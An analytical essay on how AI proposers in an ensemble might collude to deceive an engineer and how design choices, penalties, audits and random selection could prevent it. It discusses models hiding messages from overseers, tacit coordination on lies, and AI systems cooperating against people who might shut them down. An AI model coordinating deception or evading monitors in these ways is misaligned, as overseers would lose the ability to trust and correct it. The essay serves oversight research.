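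El and Zou suggest that real people might penalise made-up claims, since they know things that a simulated audience does not. Their own test with people does not settle this, because they asked participants which product description made them more likely to buy, not which one was true. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

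## What makes collusion hold together or fall apart?

Competing to be selected does not deter proposers from telling a lie that benefits them all. The lie can still fail, because each proposer has to rely on others to tell it too. How many proposers have to take part depends mostly on the selector.

### What counts as collusion

Researchers' definitions of collusion differ mainly on whether it has to be secret, benefit the colluders or involve communication.

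*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cooperative AI Foundation's broad definition of collusion as any unwanted cooperation, even between systems that share goals with each other but not with people. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires agents to coordinate secretly, break the designer's rules and gain at others' expense. Secrecy seems unnecessary, since an arrangement the models didn't try to hide would do the same harm to an engineer who missed it.

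*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, defines collusion without requiring secrecy or intent. It compares two ways in which everyone involved might behave, such as five honest answers and five false ones. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if every colluder gains and every victim loses. It is strongly collusive if both ways of behaving are also Nash equilibria.

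Strong collusion covers only lies that no model would gain from telling while the others told the truth. This distinguishes collusion from bad aims that each model holds on its own. Suppose each model gains by flattering the engineer, whatever the others do. If all five flatter her and she ends up worse off, their behaviour is weakly collusive. It is not strongly collusive, because any model could gain by flattering her alone, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

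Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that "gain" is hard to measure because nobody knows whether language models have consistent preferences. They instead define collusion by actions. A group colludes if its members communicate, the communication leads them to act harmfully, and they would not have acted that way without it. Their experiments drop the last condition because checking it means rerunning events with messages removed. Their definition counts watching another agent's past actions as communication, but it excludes systems that arrive at the same lie without any contact.

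*Colosseum* (2026) measures the damage from collusion as regret, meaning how far the outcome falls short of the best one for the intended goal. An honest mistake can cause as much regret as a deliberately false answer, so regret alone can't distinguish the two.

### A test for collusion

One test for collusion is whether a system would have answered differently if it had expected the others to answer truthfully. This test works even if the systems never exchange a message. A model that sincerely blames the cache would still blame it, and so would a model that blames it to flatter the engineer, whatever its rivals say. A colluding model would change its answer, because it gains nothing from a lie that the others expose.

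The test also flags a model that has its own reasons to lie but does so only when it expects nobody to expose it. That seems right, since its lie depends on the others' silence. The test misses a model that lies unconditionally because of its training. One truthful proposer could still expose such a model, but the prospect of exposure would not deter it.

The test is hard to run. A model may not believe the engineer when she tells it that its rivals are truthful, and the message might also make an honest model think more carefully and correct a mistake. To check for this second effect, she could send the same message with questions on which no model has a reason to lie. If those answers improve just as much, the change is probably due to extra care.

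### Drexler's six conditions

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposites that hinder it, each with a matching design choice.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems | Many systems | Ask several proposers |
| Sensitivity to defectors | Partial participation is enough | One defector ruins it | Add critics, any of which can expose a lie |
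| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Mix systems and give them conflicting roles |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Few, limited channels | Connect systems only where the task needs it |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visible | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier questions |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows all of the above | Systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Give each system only what its task requires |

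Adding more systems makes it more likely that one will defect, but this matters only if a defector can make the lie fail. In the pricing simulations of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the measured effect of collusion fell from 36% with three agents to 3% with five.

Similar systems are more likely to share a goal and to produce the same lie. Giving them opposed roles helps prevent collusion only if the roles conflict over the goal they might collude on. For example, two proposers may compete to be selected even though both would benefit from gaining access to a server. A critic rewarded for finding faults is more useful because it gains by exposing what the proposers would benefit from hiding.

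Communication lets systems agree on a story and reassure each other that they will stick to it. Drexler added this condition after his 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report. The engineer loses little by restricting communication if every model has the full logs, since discussion seldom improved answers in the experiments on that question. But any text that passes between models could carry a hidden message. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

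Repeated interaction lets systems punish a defector later, which is one way to keep prices high in a market. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that sealed bids weaken cartels because a member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. A fixed model with no memory treats each question as a single decision, so it can't punish an earlier defection. The engineer loses this protection if she lets her models keep notes between jobs, and may lose it if developers retrain them on old transcripts.

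Collusion depends on common knowledge. Each system must want to lie, expect the others to lie, and expect them to expect the same of it. Drexler suggests leaving general knowledge of the situation out of a system's training. That is difficult with large language models, which learn from very broad collections of text and probably know what an ensemble is. The engineer can more easily withhold the particulars, such as how many proposers she has asked, which ones they are and how she will choose.

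In a footnote to the 2019 report, Drexler considers systems capable enough to work out these particulars themselves. He argues that they would also realise that other systems have different knowledge and opposing roles, and conclude that joint deception was too risky. That argument depends on the ensemble being diverse. Systems that realised the others were much like themselves could conclude that the risk was acceptable.

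### A lie told once

A simple example shows how the number of proposers interacts with their confidence in each other. Suppose n proposers answer one question, and a joint lie succeeds only if all of them tell it. Each proposer earns 10 points for a successful lie, nothing for a failed one, and 1 point for a truthful answer.

If a proposer thinks that each of the others will hold to the lie with probability 0.9, independently, it expects lying to earn

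10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

points. With five proposers that is 6.6 points, so lying pays. It continues to pay with up to 22 proposers, where the expected gain is 1.09 points, and stops paying at 23. Raising the reward for a truthful answer to 5 points lowers the limit to 7 proposers.

Suppose a successful lie is worth D to a proposer and the truth is worth t. If the lie succeeds only when all n proposers keep to it, and each of the others does so independently with probability h, then lying has at least as high an expected value as telling the truth when n is at most 1 + ln(t/D)/ln h.

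| Chance that each other proposer holds | Largest group in which lying pays, truth worth 1 | Truth worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 4 |
| 90% | 22 | 7 |
| 99% | 230 | 69 |

Changing the proposers' confidence in each other would affect collusion much more than adding as many proposers as the engineer could practically run. If each proposer were 99% sure that each of the others would lie too, she would need 231 proposers to make lying unprofitable at the lower reward for truth. With five proposers, she would have to reduce that confidence below 56% at the lower reward, or below 84% if truth were worth 5.

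The example takes that confidence as given, but it depends on what the proposers expect of each other. If all five start out 90% sure, each expects to do better by lying, so they all lie and their confidence turns out to be justified. If they all start out 50% sure, each expects to do better by telling the truth and accepting the lower reward, so the same models with the same goals are honest. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which will occur. The engineer therefore benefits from keeping the proposers uncertain about each other, even if she can't change what they want.

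The calculation also assumes that each proposer decides independently. If the others are copies of one model that hold or defect together, the chance that they all hold is 90% however many there are. Lying is then worth 9 points, more than telling the truth earns at either reward. Twenty proposers, consisting of four runs each of five models, might therefore be no harder to coordinate than five. Correlations between models' errors don't show how many independent decisions a mixed ensemble makes, because models that make different mistakes could still respond the same way to an opportunity to deceive.

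### How many colluders the selector requires

In the example, any single proposer could make the lie fail, but under a majority vote one proposer can't. With five voters, a lie needs three votes, so a lying proposer needs at least two of the other four to join it. If each independently sticks to the lie with probability 0.9, that happens 99.6% of the time, compared with 66% when all four must stick to it. Adding voters makes the lie even more likely to win, for the same reason that adding honest voters makes a majority more reliable in Condorcet's theorem. The liars must agree on one false answer, though, because three different lies could lose to two matching truthful answers.

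The table assumes that honest systems know the right answer and that the colluders have settled on one lie.

| Selector | Colluders needed to pass a lie | Colluders needed to block the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among five proposers | 3 | 3 |
| Unanimous answer from five proposers | 5 | 1 |
| One judging model | The judge alone | The judge alone |
| Any critic can veto a proposal | The lie's proposer and every critic | 1 critic |
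| Any system can object, and only objections that pass a check count | Every system that could show the flaw | No number is enough |

*Accord* (2026) is a design for settling disputes on a blockchain. Its jurors vote, so honest jurors must control most of the money staked on the outcome. An attacker can buy a majority of the stake or bribe the jurors, so a false verdict costs whichever is cheaper. Other jobs, such as supplying the records used to draw the jury, need only one honest participant. The design also sets aside part of the fees to reward anyone whose appeal proves justified.

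A checkable objection is powerful because one honest system can reduce a large dispute to something tiny. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, give a method for disputes about totals. Suppose a proposer understates the memory that the library leaked over about a million requests:

1. The engineer asks it for separate totals for the first and second half of the requests. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too.
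2. An honest rival, which knows the real figures, names a half where the total is false.
3. She asks the first proposer to split that half again, and the rival again names a false part.
4. After 20 rounds a single request remains. She looks it up and finds that the claim about it is false.

She never has to add up a million numbers or judge which system argues better. Canetti and colleagues use this method to choose the more accurate of two prediction models while consulting the true answers only once. Reaching the same precision with a single untrusted helper would require consulting the true answers for almost every input.

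These guarantees assume that one of the two helpers is honest, or that the two have opposed goals. With them, the engineer needs only one honest system, but they do not provide that system. The honest helper may also need an enormous amount of computation, even when it can inspect both prediction models in full.

### False alarms and uncheckable objections

If any critic can stop a proposal, a mistaken or malicious critic can block a good one. In *Prio* (2017), for example, a system in which several servers compute statistics without seeing any individual's data, one malicious server can make the others reject a valid contribution.

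Critics' honest mistakes can be a bigger problem. If each of ten critics independently objects to 5% of good answers, about 40% of good answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) draw at least one false objection. If the proposers deceived the engineer on one question in a thousand, she would face about 400 false alarms for each real deception and would soon be tempted to ignore objections. If she instead discarded every answer that drew an objection, she would lose 40% of the good ones.

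An automatic check solves this if it is practical for the engineer to run it on every objection. Otherwise, dishonest systems can hide the real objection among many false ones or exhaust the resources of whoever has to make it. Some blockchain systems face this problem because they accept a claim about a computation's result unless someone proves it wrong in time. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a procedure that gives an honest party an exponential advantage in money and computing over any number of dishonest ones. But *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) notes that many malicious parties can overwhelm an honest challenger's ability to dispute all their claims. The dispute procedure therefore matters as much as having an honest challenger.

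The objection also has to reach the engineer. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) examines BoLD, a system that protects roughly $10 billion in assets and went live in February 2025. An attacker could pay to keep a challenger's messages out of the record until the deadline passed. The challenger might need a budget of at least $12 million to guarantee that it could outbid the attacker. The engineer's critics don't have to buy space in a record, but they need a channel to her that the proposers can't block or rewrite. A model that summarises all the criticism before she reads it could leave out the one objection that mattered.

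Many objections are impossible to check. One critic might say that a proposed fix will leave the server open to attack in some rare situation next year, while four proposers deny it. Canetti and colleagues prove that if a learner sees only randomly chosen examples of the truth, it can't refute a cheating helper that insists the wrong model is right until it sees an example on which the models differ. Detecting a difference that appears in one case in 10,000 takes about 10,000 examples. The same limit applies to the engineer, so having one honest critic gives her no guarantee in this situation, because she can't tell whether that critic is the honest one.

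She can still avoid acting on the disputed claim, for example by restarting the server each night and restricting its network access while she investigates, or by choosing a fix that nobody disputes. But if she always backs down when one system objects, that system can block any plan. How much delay she should accept depends on how much harm waiting would do and how bad the outcome would be if the objector is right.

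### Remedies from human institutions

Human cartels also depend on trust between members, and governments have found ways to undermine it. Idowu and colleagues match these methods to AI systems and describe where they are likely to fail.

Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. In the one-shot example, a reward of more than 10 points for exposing a joint lie would make defection the better choice for a proposer even if all the others were certain to stick to the lie.

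A reward that large would also encourage false accusations, so the engineer should reward only reports she can confirm. A human informer can hand over emails, but a model may have nothing except its own account. Tacit collusion leaves no messages, so leniency is weakest there, where she needs it most. Leniency can still help when a lie is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, she might never think to inspect the library, but could confirm the bug in an hour once a model pointed to it.

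Idowu and colleagues raise two further problems. Systems that interact repeatedly might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. A model may also take part in collusion without representing it as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess.

Penalties reduce the expected gain from lying. If a proposer lost 10 points when caught lying, lying would be worthwhile in groups of up to 6, compared with 22 without the penalty. There is some evidence that penalties also work on language models. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that enforcement reduced collusion between models, while a prohibition in the prompt did not.

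A penalty deters collusion only if whoever bears it loses something. A fined company loses money and expects to be in business next year, but a fixed model loses nothing when it is dropped or when a rival is selected. The engineer could instead penalise the developer by cancelling her subscription, or the developer could penalise collusion in training. But a developer can release a slightly altered model under a new name with a clean record, and training against detected collusion may also teach a model to avoid detection. Even when investigators can show that a group colluded, they may be unable to tell which system or which part of its training was responsible.

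Audits depend on what the auditor can see, and messages alone are often not enough to reveal collusion. Rose and colleagues tested agents that cheated at blackjack by signalling in public. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts and caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs, even with examples of collusion from other tasks to guide it. Detectors that read the agents' internal activity did far better. With the best method for each of four models, they gave a collusive run a higher score than an honest one at least 99% of the time.

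The researchers had told those agents to collude. The detectors worked less reliably in other groups' environments, where collusion arose without instructions. In one of these environments, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so an auditor reading transcripts would have missed nearly all of it. The engineer also can't read the internal activity of models she rents from five companies. Each developer could inspect its own model, but a joint audit would need all five to cooperate.

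Even with full access, an auditor could mistake the shared habits of similar models for coordination. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying episodes under changed conditions, which is far easier with AI systems than with companies. In practice, an auditor can test for collusion by rerunning a model with its messages removed or with different information about its rivals.

Changing a group's membership can also unsettle it. Three French mobile operators avoided selling low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012 and forced them to compete. The engineer could draw five proposers at random for each question from a pool of ten. Suppose one of the ten is honest and the other nine would collude, each certain that the others would too. A colluder that is picked faces a 4 in 9 chance that the honest model is among the other four, which cuts the expected value of its lie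 from 10 points to 5.6. That is still more than a reward of 1, but it would be less than a reward of 6.

Drawing proposers at random is easy and also keeps them from knowing who their partners are. It helps only if the pool contains a model that would break the collusion, and adding a new model doesn't guarantee that. Free Mobile could win customers by undercutting the other carriers, but a new model built on the same base as an existing one may have no more reason to defect than the model it replaced.

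## Could proposers coordinate without communicating?

Suppose the engineer keeps her five proposers apart. Each gets the logs, writes one answer and remembers nothing afterwards. To deceive her together, each would have to expect the other four to lie, and if she counts votes, enough of them would have to choose the same lie. Yudkowsky argues that very capable systems could do this without communicating. Game theory describes ways this could work, and experiments show that language models have some of the necessary abilities.

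### Yudkowsky's objection

When Drexler republished his argument in 2022, Yudkowsky replied by imagining 20 systems, all much smarter than people. His objection rests on three premises:

- The systems all do better by cooperating with each other than by exposing each other.
- Each system can predict whether the others will cooperate if it does.
- People cannot join the bargain, because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

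The systems would not need similar goals, because Yudkowsky thinks that almost any two systems could gain something by cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites. They would not need to exchange messages either. Each could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

Drexler asked his critics to state their assumptions, as Paul Christiano had in 2015, and said that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem." Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible group of 20 superintelligent systems would include a defector, but he was talking about the systems that current training methods are likely to produce. He also found it plausible that people could keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he doubted that such systems could do anything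 important enough to protect the world before someone built stronger ones. Drexler thought they could, by excelling at bounded tasks such as engineering design, planning and testing defences.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for avoiding Drexler's approach was that systems that look for each other's deceptions have to reason about minds and about deceiving them. He thought it would be safer, though still very dangerous, to build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem and to shut the project down if it starts thinking about minds.

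### What the systems stand to gain

Drexler's main reply to the first premise was that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being a unified agent with goals. A language model learns to predict text. It can imitate a character with goals, but that does not give the model goals of its own. A system with no goals beyond its answer gains nothing from a joint deception. This reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now that developers also train language models to act as agents.

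Another participant in the discussion argued that the systems would have goals, but that these would make them enemies. Two systems with different long-term plans for the world would need the same resources, so one's gain would be the other's loss and any alliance would be temporary. Yudkowsky endorsed a reply based on what would happen if people shut down both systems.

| Outcome | Value to system 1 | Value to system 2 | Total |
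|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut down both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An even chance of taking control is worth 0.5 to each system, and a shutdown is worth 0. Both systems therefore gain by working together against the people who might shut them down, even if they later fight each other for control. The game would be zero-sum only if each system disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Losing would then be worth −1, so an even chance of winning would be worth 0 on average, and neither system would have a reason to prefer it to a shutdown.

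The participant who had called the game zero-sum replied that a shutdown was very unlikely in the long run, leaving only the two outcomes in which one system wins. This reply rules out by assumption the situation Drexler cares about, in which people still decide what to do with the systems' answers.

The same distinction applies to the engineer's proposers. If each cares only about being selected, and she selects exactly one, their payoffs add up to a fixed total, so a joint lie can't make all of them better off. It can only if they also want something outside the contest, such as access to the server. Rewarding proposers only for beating each other therefore removes the motive for collusion if the reward is all they want, but the engineer can't confirm that from the contest's design.

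### Whether people can join the bargain

Yudkowsky excludes people from this coordination because he thinks only systems that can predict each other can rely on each other's conditional promises. He adds that anyone who could predict the systems that well could bargain with one of them, or build one they knew would cooperate, and so would not need several.

Two objections from the same discussion weaken this argument. First, some of the systems might partly share people's aims and prefer people as partners. Second, people will probably stop using a model they catch lying but keep using one that exposed the lie, so even a system with no concern for people could benefit from telling the truth. To offer this second incentive, the engineer only has to check a model's report and keep her promise, without predicting what the model will do. The exclusion is more convincing for claims she can't check,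 because she can't tell which system deserves the reward.

A participant in a related discussion argued that Drexler is right about large, carefully designed ensembles and Yudkowsky is right about two systems with few constraints, as in AI debate. Two such debaters would become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable. Debate is zero-sum only in the rewards that the designers assign, and the debaters may want other things. Each debater also has only one partner to predict, whereas a proposer in a large ensemble may have to rely on many.

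The same participant favoured giving AI systems work in which bad advice wastes time but can't produce a wrong result. For example, a program that searches for the best plan can use an AI system's hints about where to look first, but discard a plan only when it has proved that a better one exists. Colluding systems could slow this program down but would have little influence over its result.

### A joint lie as a Prisoner's Dilemma

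The second premise, that the systems can predict each other, matters most when each would gain by exposing the others. Suppose the engineer offers a reward for exposing a joint lie, and the reward is worth more than the lie. Two proposers then face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would benefit from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Cooperating here means keeping to the lie, and defecting means telling the truth. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below in its experiments.

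| | B keeps to the lie | B tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the lie | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A tells the truth | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by telling the truth, and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to tell the truth, although both would do better if both lied.

Yudkowsky's premise casts doubt on the step "whatever B does", because if A and B reason in similar ways, A's own decision is evidence about B's. If A thinks B will make the same choice with probability s, A expects 2s − (1 − s), or 3s − 1, from lying and 3(1 − s) from telling the truth. Lying looks better when s is above two thirds.

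Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way. On the usual causal view, B's answer does not depend on A's, so A should tell the truth no matter how similar they are. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to follow what he calls logical decision theory, in which a system chooses as if it were also choosing for every system that reasons the same way. Such systems would cooperate in a single game without communicating.

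Copies of one model are the clearest case. Drexler accepted that copies "collude" in a trivial sense, because they give the same answer to the same input, but he thought designers could limit what this collusion could achieve. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared information, and without a common clock they can't time their actions together. A copy that lies also risks an auditor rerunning it under changed conditions.

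Even a proposer willing to cooperate with its rivals has to recognise when to do so. One participant noted that a model often can't tell whether a question comes from a user or from a training exercise in which its developer will correct it for a wrong answer. The proposer would have to decide that a particular question was worth lying about, and trust that its rivals had independently decided the same.

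### Programs that read each other's code

Game theory has a more exact version of conditional cooperation. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

One of Tennenholtz's programs, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and get 2 points each. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once, because neither player can switch programs without the other's program detecting it.

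CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a program that does the same thing but has one extra space in its code. More flexible ways of reading code have also proved unreliable. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top programs ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate each other instead. Language models may be better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

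A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", can cooperate with programs unlike itself. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

It is less obvious what two DupocBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same kind of proof. This looks like an endless regress that should end in defection, but for a large enough maximum length they cooperate. The reasoning goes as follows:

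1. Let P be the statement that the two programs cooperate with each other.
2. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this by examining the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. So a proof of P exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

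The argument for Löb's theorem starts with the sentence L, "If this sentence has a proof, then P is true." Suppose L has a proof. Then L's condition is met, so the system can prove P, and by step 2, P is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, P is true. That is what L states, so this argument is itself a proof of L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

Cooperating by default does not have the same effect. Duclaux and colleagues also studied CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other because, by the same argument, the expectation of defection is self-fulfilling. When a CupodBot meets a DupocBot, the CupodBot cooperates and the DupocBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by noting that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program produces the other. The two must therefore make opposite choices, and DupocBot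 can't be the one that cooperates.

None of the engineer's proposers could do this to the others. Their developers mostly keep the models' parameters private, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will write. But these programs show that reliable knowledge of how the other side decides can be enough for collusion, without private messages or repeated meetings, even when exposing the lie brings a greater reward.

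### What if each program knows only a little?

Duclaux and colleagues then asked how much of that knowledge cooperation requires. In their second model, a program sees only a signal about its opponent and uses it to judge which program it faces. It cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would want to cooperate with is high enough. They call the required probability the program's caution. They measure transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

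They tested this with a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. They worked out the equilibria for each level of transparency and simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population became fully cooperative. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, and when the signals came from similarities in the programs' code, it was 0.07. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

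These thresholds come from two-player games among eight short programs, so we can learn little about language models from the exact figures. The thresholds also depend partly on how Duclaux and colleagues treat an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Treating it the other way still gives full cooperation at high transparency, but not through a single threshold. The qualitative result is more useful. Hiding some information may have no effect until the proposers' transparency falls below a threshold that the engineer cannot locate.

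A more general theorem of theirs covers the case where each player could replace its program with one that gives off the same signal but acts differently. The only stable outcomes in which each player settles on one program are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. So transparency supports collusion only if it reveals how a system will act when it matters.

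### How willing are real models to cooperate?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives some idea of what a proposer could infer from a rival's name. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games over 51,906 trials. In games where players do best by coordinating, the models scored similarly, between 0.62 and 0.85. Their cooperation rates varied widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

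A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, but cooperation could change sharply between generations from the same developer. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A proposer could therefore predict a rival's behavior better from its exact model than from its developer.

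Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models had this information. The last round is most like the engineer's single question, because there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

| Model | Cooperates after the other player cooperated | Cooperates after the other player defected | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
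| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

If these habits carried over to a joint lie that needed every proposer to take part, one Gemini 3 Pro among them would be enough to break it. Five models that each cooperated 57% of the time, independently, would all cooperate only 6% of the time. But it is doubtful that the habits would carry over. Cooperating in these games hurts nobody, and the Claude models often cited fairness and mutual benefit when explaining their choices. A model that cooperates because it values fairness might be especially reluctant to help other models deceive a user.

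The comparison is also incomplete because only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other. The nine stronger models played against fixed strategies such as "copy the opponent's last move", with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Affonso therefore has no data on how Claude Opus 4.6 plays against Gemini 3 Pro, and the models' overall rates partly reflect the different opponents they faced.

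### Does hiding identities help?

The engineer can easily withhold the names of the other models from her proposers. The results on transparency suggest that she should, since a proposer could use the names to judge whether its rivals are likely to cooperate. But only a few developers sell the most capable models, so a proposer could make a good guess about which models it is competing with. A proposer that assumes its rivals think as it does wouldn't need their names to coordinate.

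Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked language models to give the same answer as a partner, described either as an identical copy or as "another person". The description clearly changed what the models wrote about their partner in their reasoning, but it made little difference to how often their answers matched. This is weak evidence that the models were not using their similarity to a copy in the way Yudkowsky expects of more capable systems. However, the models had no reason to betray each other, so the experiment did not test whether they would trust each other.

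Proposers may also not know whether their rivals would lie, and this ignorance may protect the engineer more. She worries about a model that is honest whenever she can check its answers and lies when she can't, and her proposers have the same problem with each other. A rival's public record consists mostly of answers to ordinary questions, so it may not show what the rival would do on the one question where lying would benefit it. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that a program tested from outside can act differently on any input that was not in the test.

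Better tools for reading models' internal activity could remove this protection. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help one AI system reason about what another will do. The same tools could help the engineer detect a deceptive proposer, so she would want to use them without giving the proposers access.

### Choosing the same answer

Some joint lies require only that the proposers trust each other. Others also require several proposers to pick the same falsehood from many possible ones, which is a matching problem.

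The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people are good at matching each other's choices without communicating. If two people each try to name the same number from 1 to 100 to win a prize, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. Options that stand out like this are called focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One version of each question asked for a free choice, and another offered points for matching a partner. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the coordination index is

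Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1)/(n(n − 1)).

The index is the chance that two players drawn at random chose the same option. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised score, which is about 1 when players choose at random. For example, if six of ten players choose one of five options and the other four choose another, the index is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47, and the normalised score is 2.33. The highest possible score with five options is 5.

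| | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Large Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Large Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models matched each other about as well as people did, or better, mostly because they already agreed when they had no reason to. Trying to match improved their scores only a little, while it improved people's scores a lot. An engineer who sees her proposers agree should therefore compare that with how often they agree when they have no incentive to.

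Each row for the models covers a single family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of seven Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, people clearly outscored them on the Nottingham questions. Models from a single family scored substantially higher than the mixed pool because their answers varied less. If two players find different options most striking, they have no shared focal point.

Ballestero and colleagues found a similar pattern with open questions, such as naming a city. When trying to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Different models matched less often than copies but more often than people. Unlike the Llama and Qwen models in the table, these models clearly responded to the incentive, agreeing more when rewarded for matching and less when rewarded for differing. However, copies that were trying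 to differ still gave the same answer 27% of the time.

Longer reasoning did not clearly improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse, when Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. At the higher settings, the model often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so this was a poor way to match a partner's choice. When people had to guess a partner's choice from the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, they mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979, the only prime number.

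This counts against the idea that systems will coordinate better just because they can think for longer. Model size may matter more. Aharon and colleagues used a bargaining game in which two players divided disks on a board without communicating, and both lost points for every disk they disagreed about. They paired GPT-oss models with the recorded choices of students. The students' average payoff was 18.8 points with the 20-billion-parameter model and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter one. The models' own payoff hardly changed, and more reasoning again brought no clear benefit.

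### Why a convincing lie is harder to match

In these experiments, players succeeded with any answer they both gave. A lie about the server must also serve the proposers' aims and survive the engineer's checks. The most striking falsehood may fail one of these tests, and the proposers might disagree about which falsehood passes both. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent* that different models notice different options, so mixed groups match less often than groups of one model. They also note that agreement is weaker on harder targets.

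A diagnosis also has several parts, such as a cause, the log entry that reveals it, the time it began and a fix. If two copies of a model matched on each part 72% of the time, as they did on Ballestero and colleagues' simple questions, and the parts were independent, they would match on all four only 27% of the time. In practice, the parts constrain each other, which would make matching easier, but each part is also harder to match than the name of a city. Honest proposers don't have this problem, because they can all arrive at the true cause from the same logs without predicting each other's answers.

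The engineer can use this difference by asking each proposer separately for evidence and details. She should also avoid questions with very few possible answers. "Is this library safe?" has only one false answer, so proposers that lie will give the same answer without communicating.

Proposers can easily match some lies even on open questions, because different models already tend to make some of the same mistakes. One of these shared mistakes is a natural choice for proposers trying to lie, and it would also look like an honest error. In the engineer's case, they might all blame the cache.

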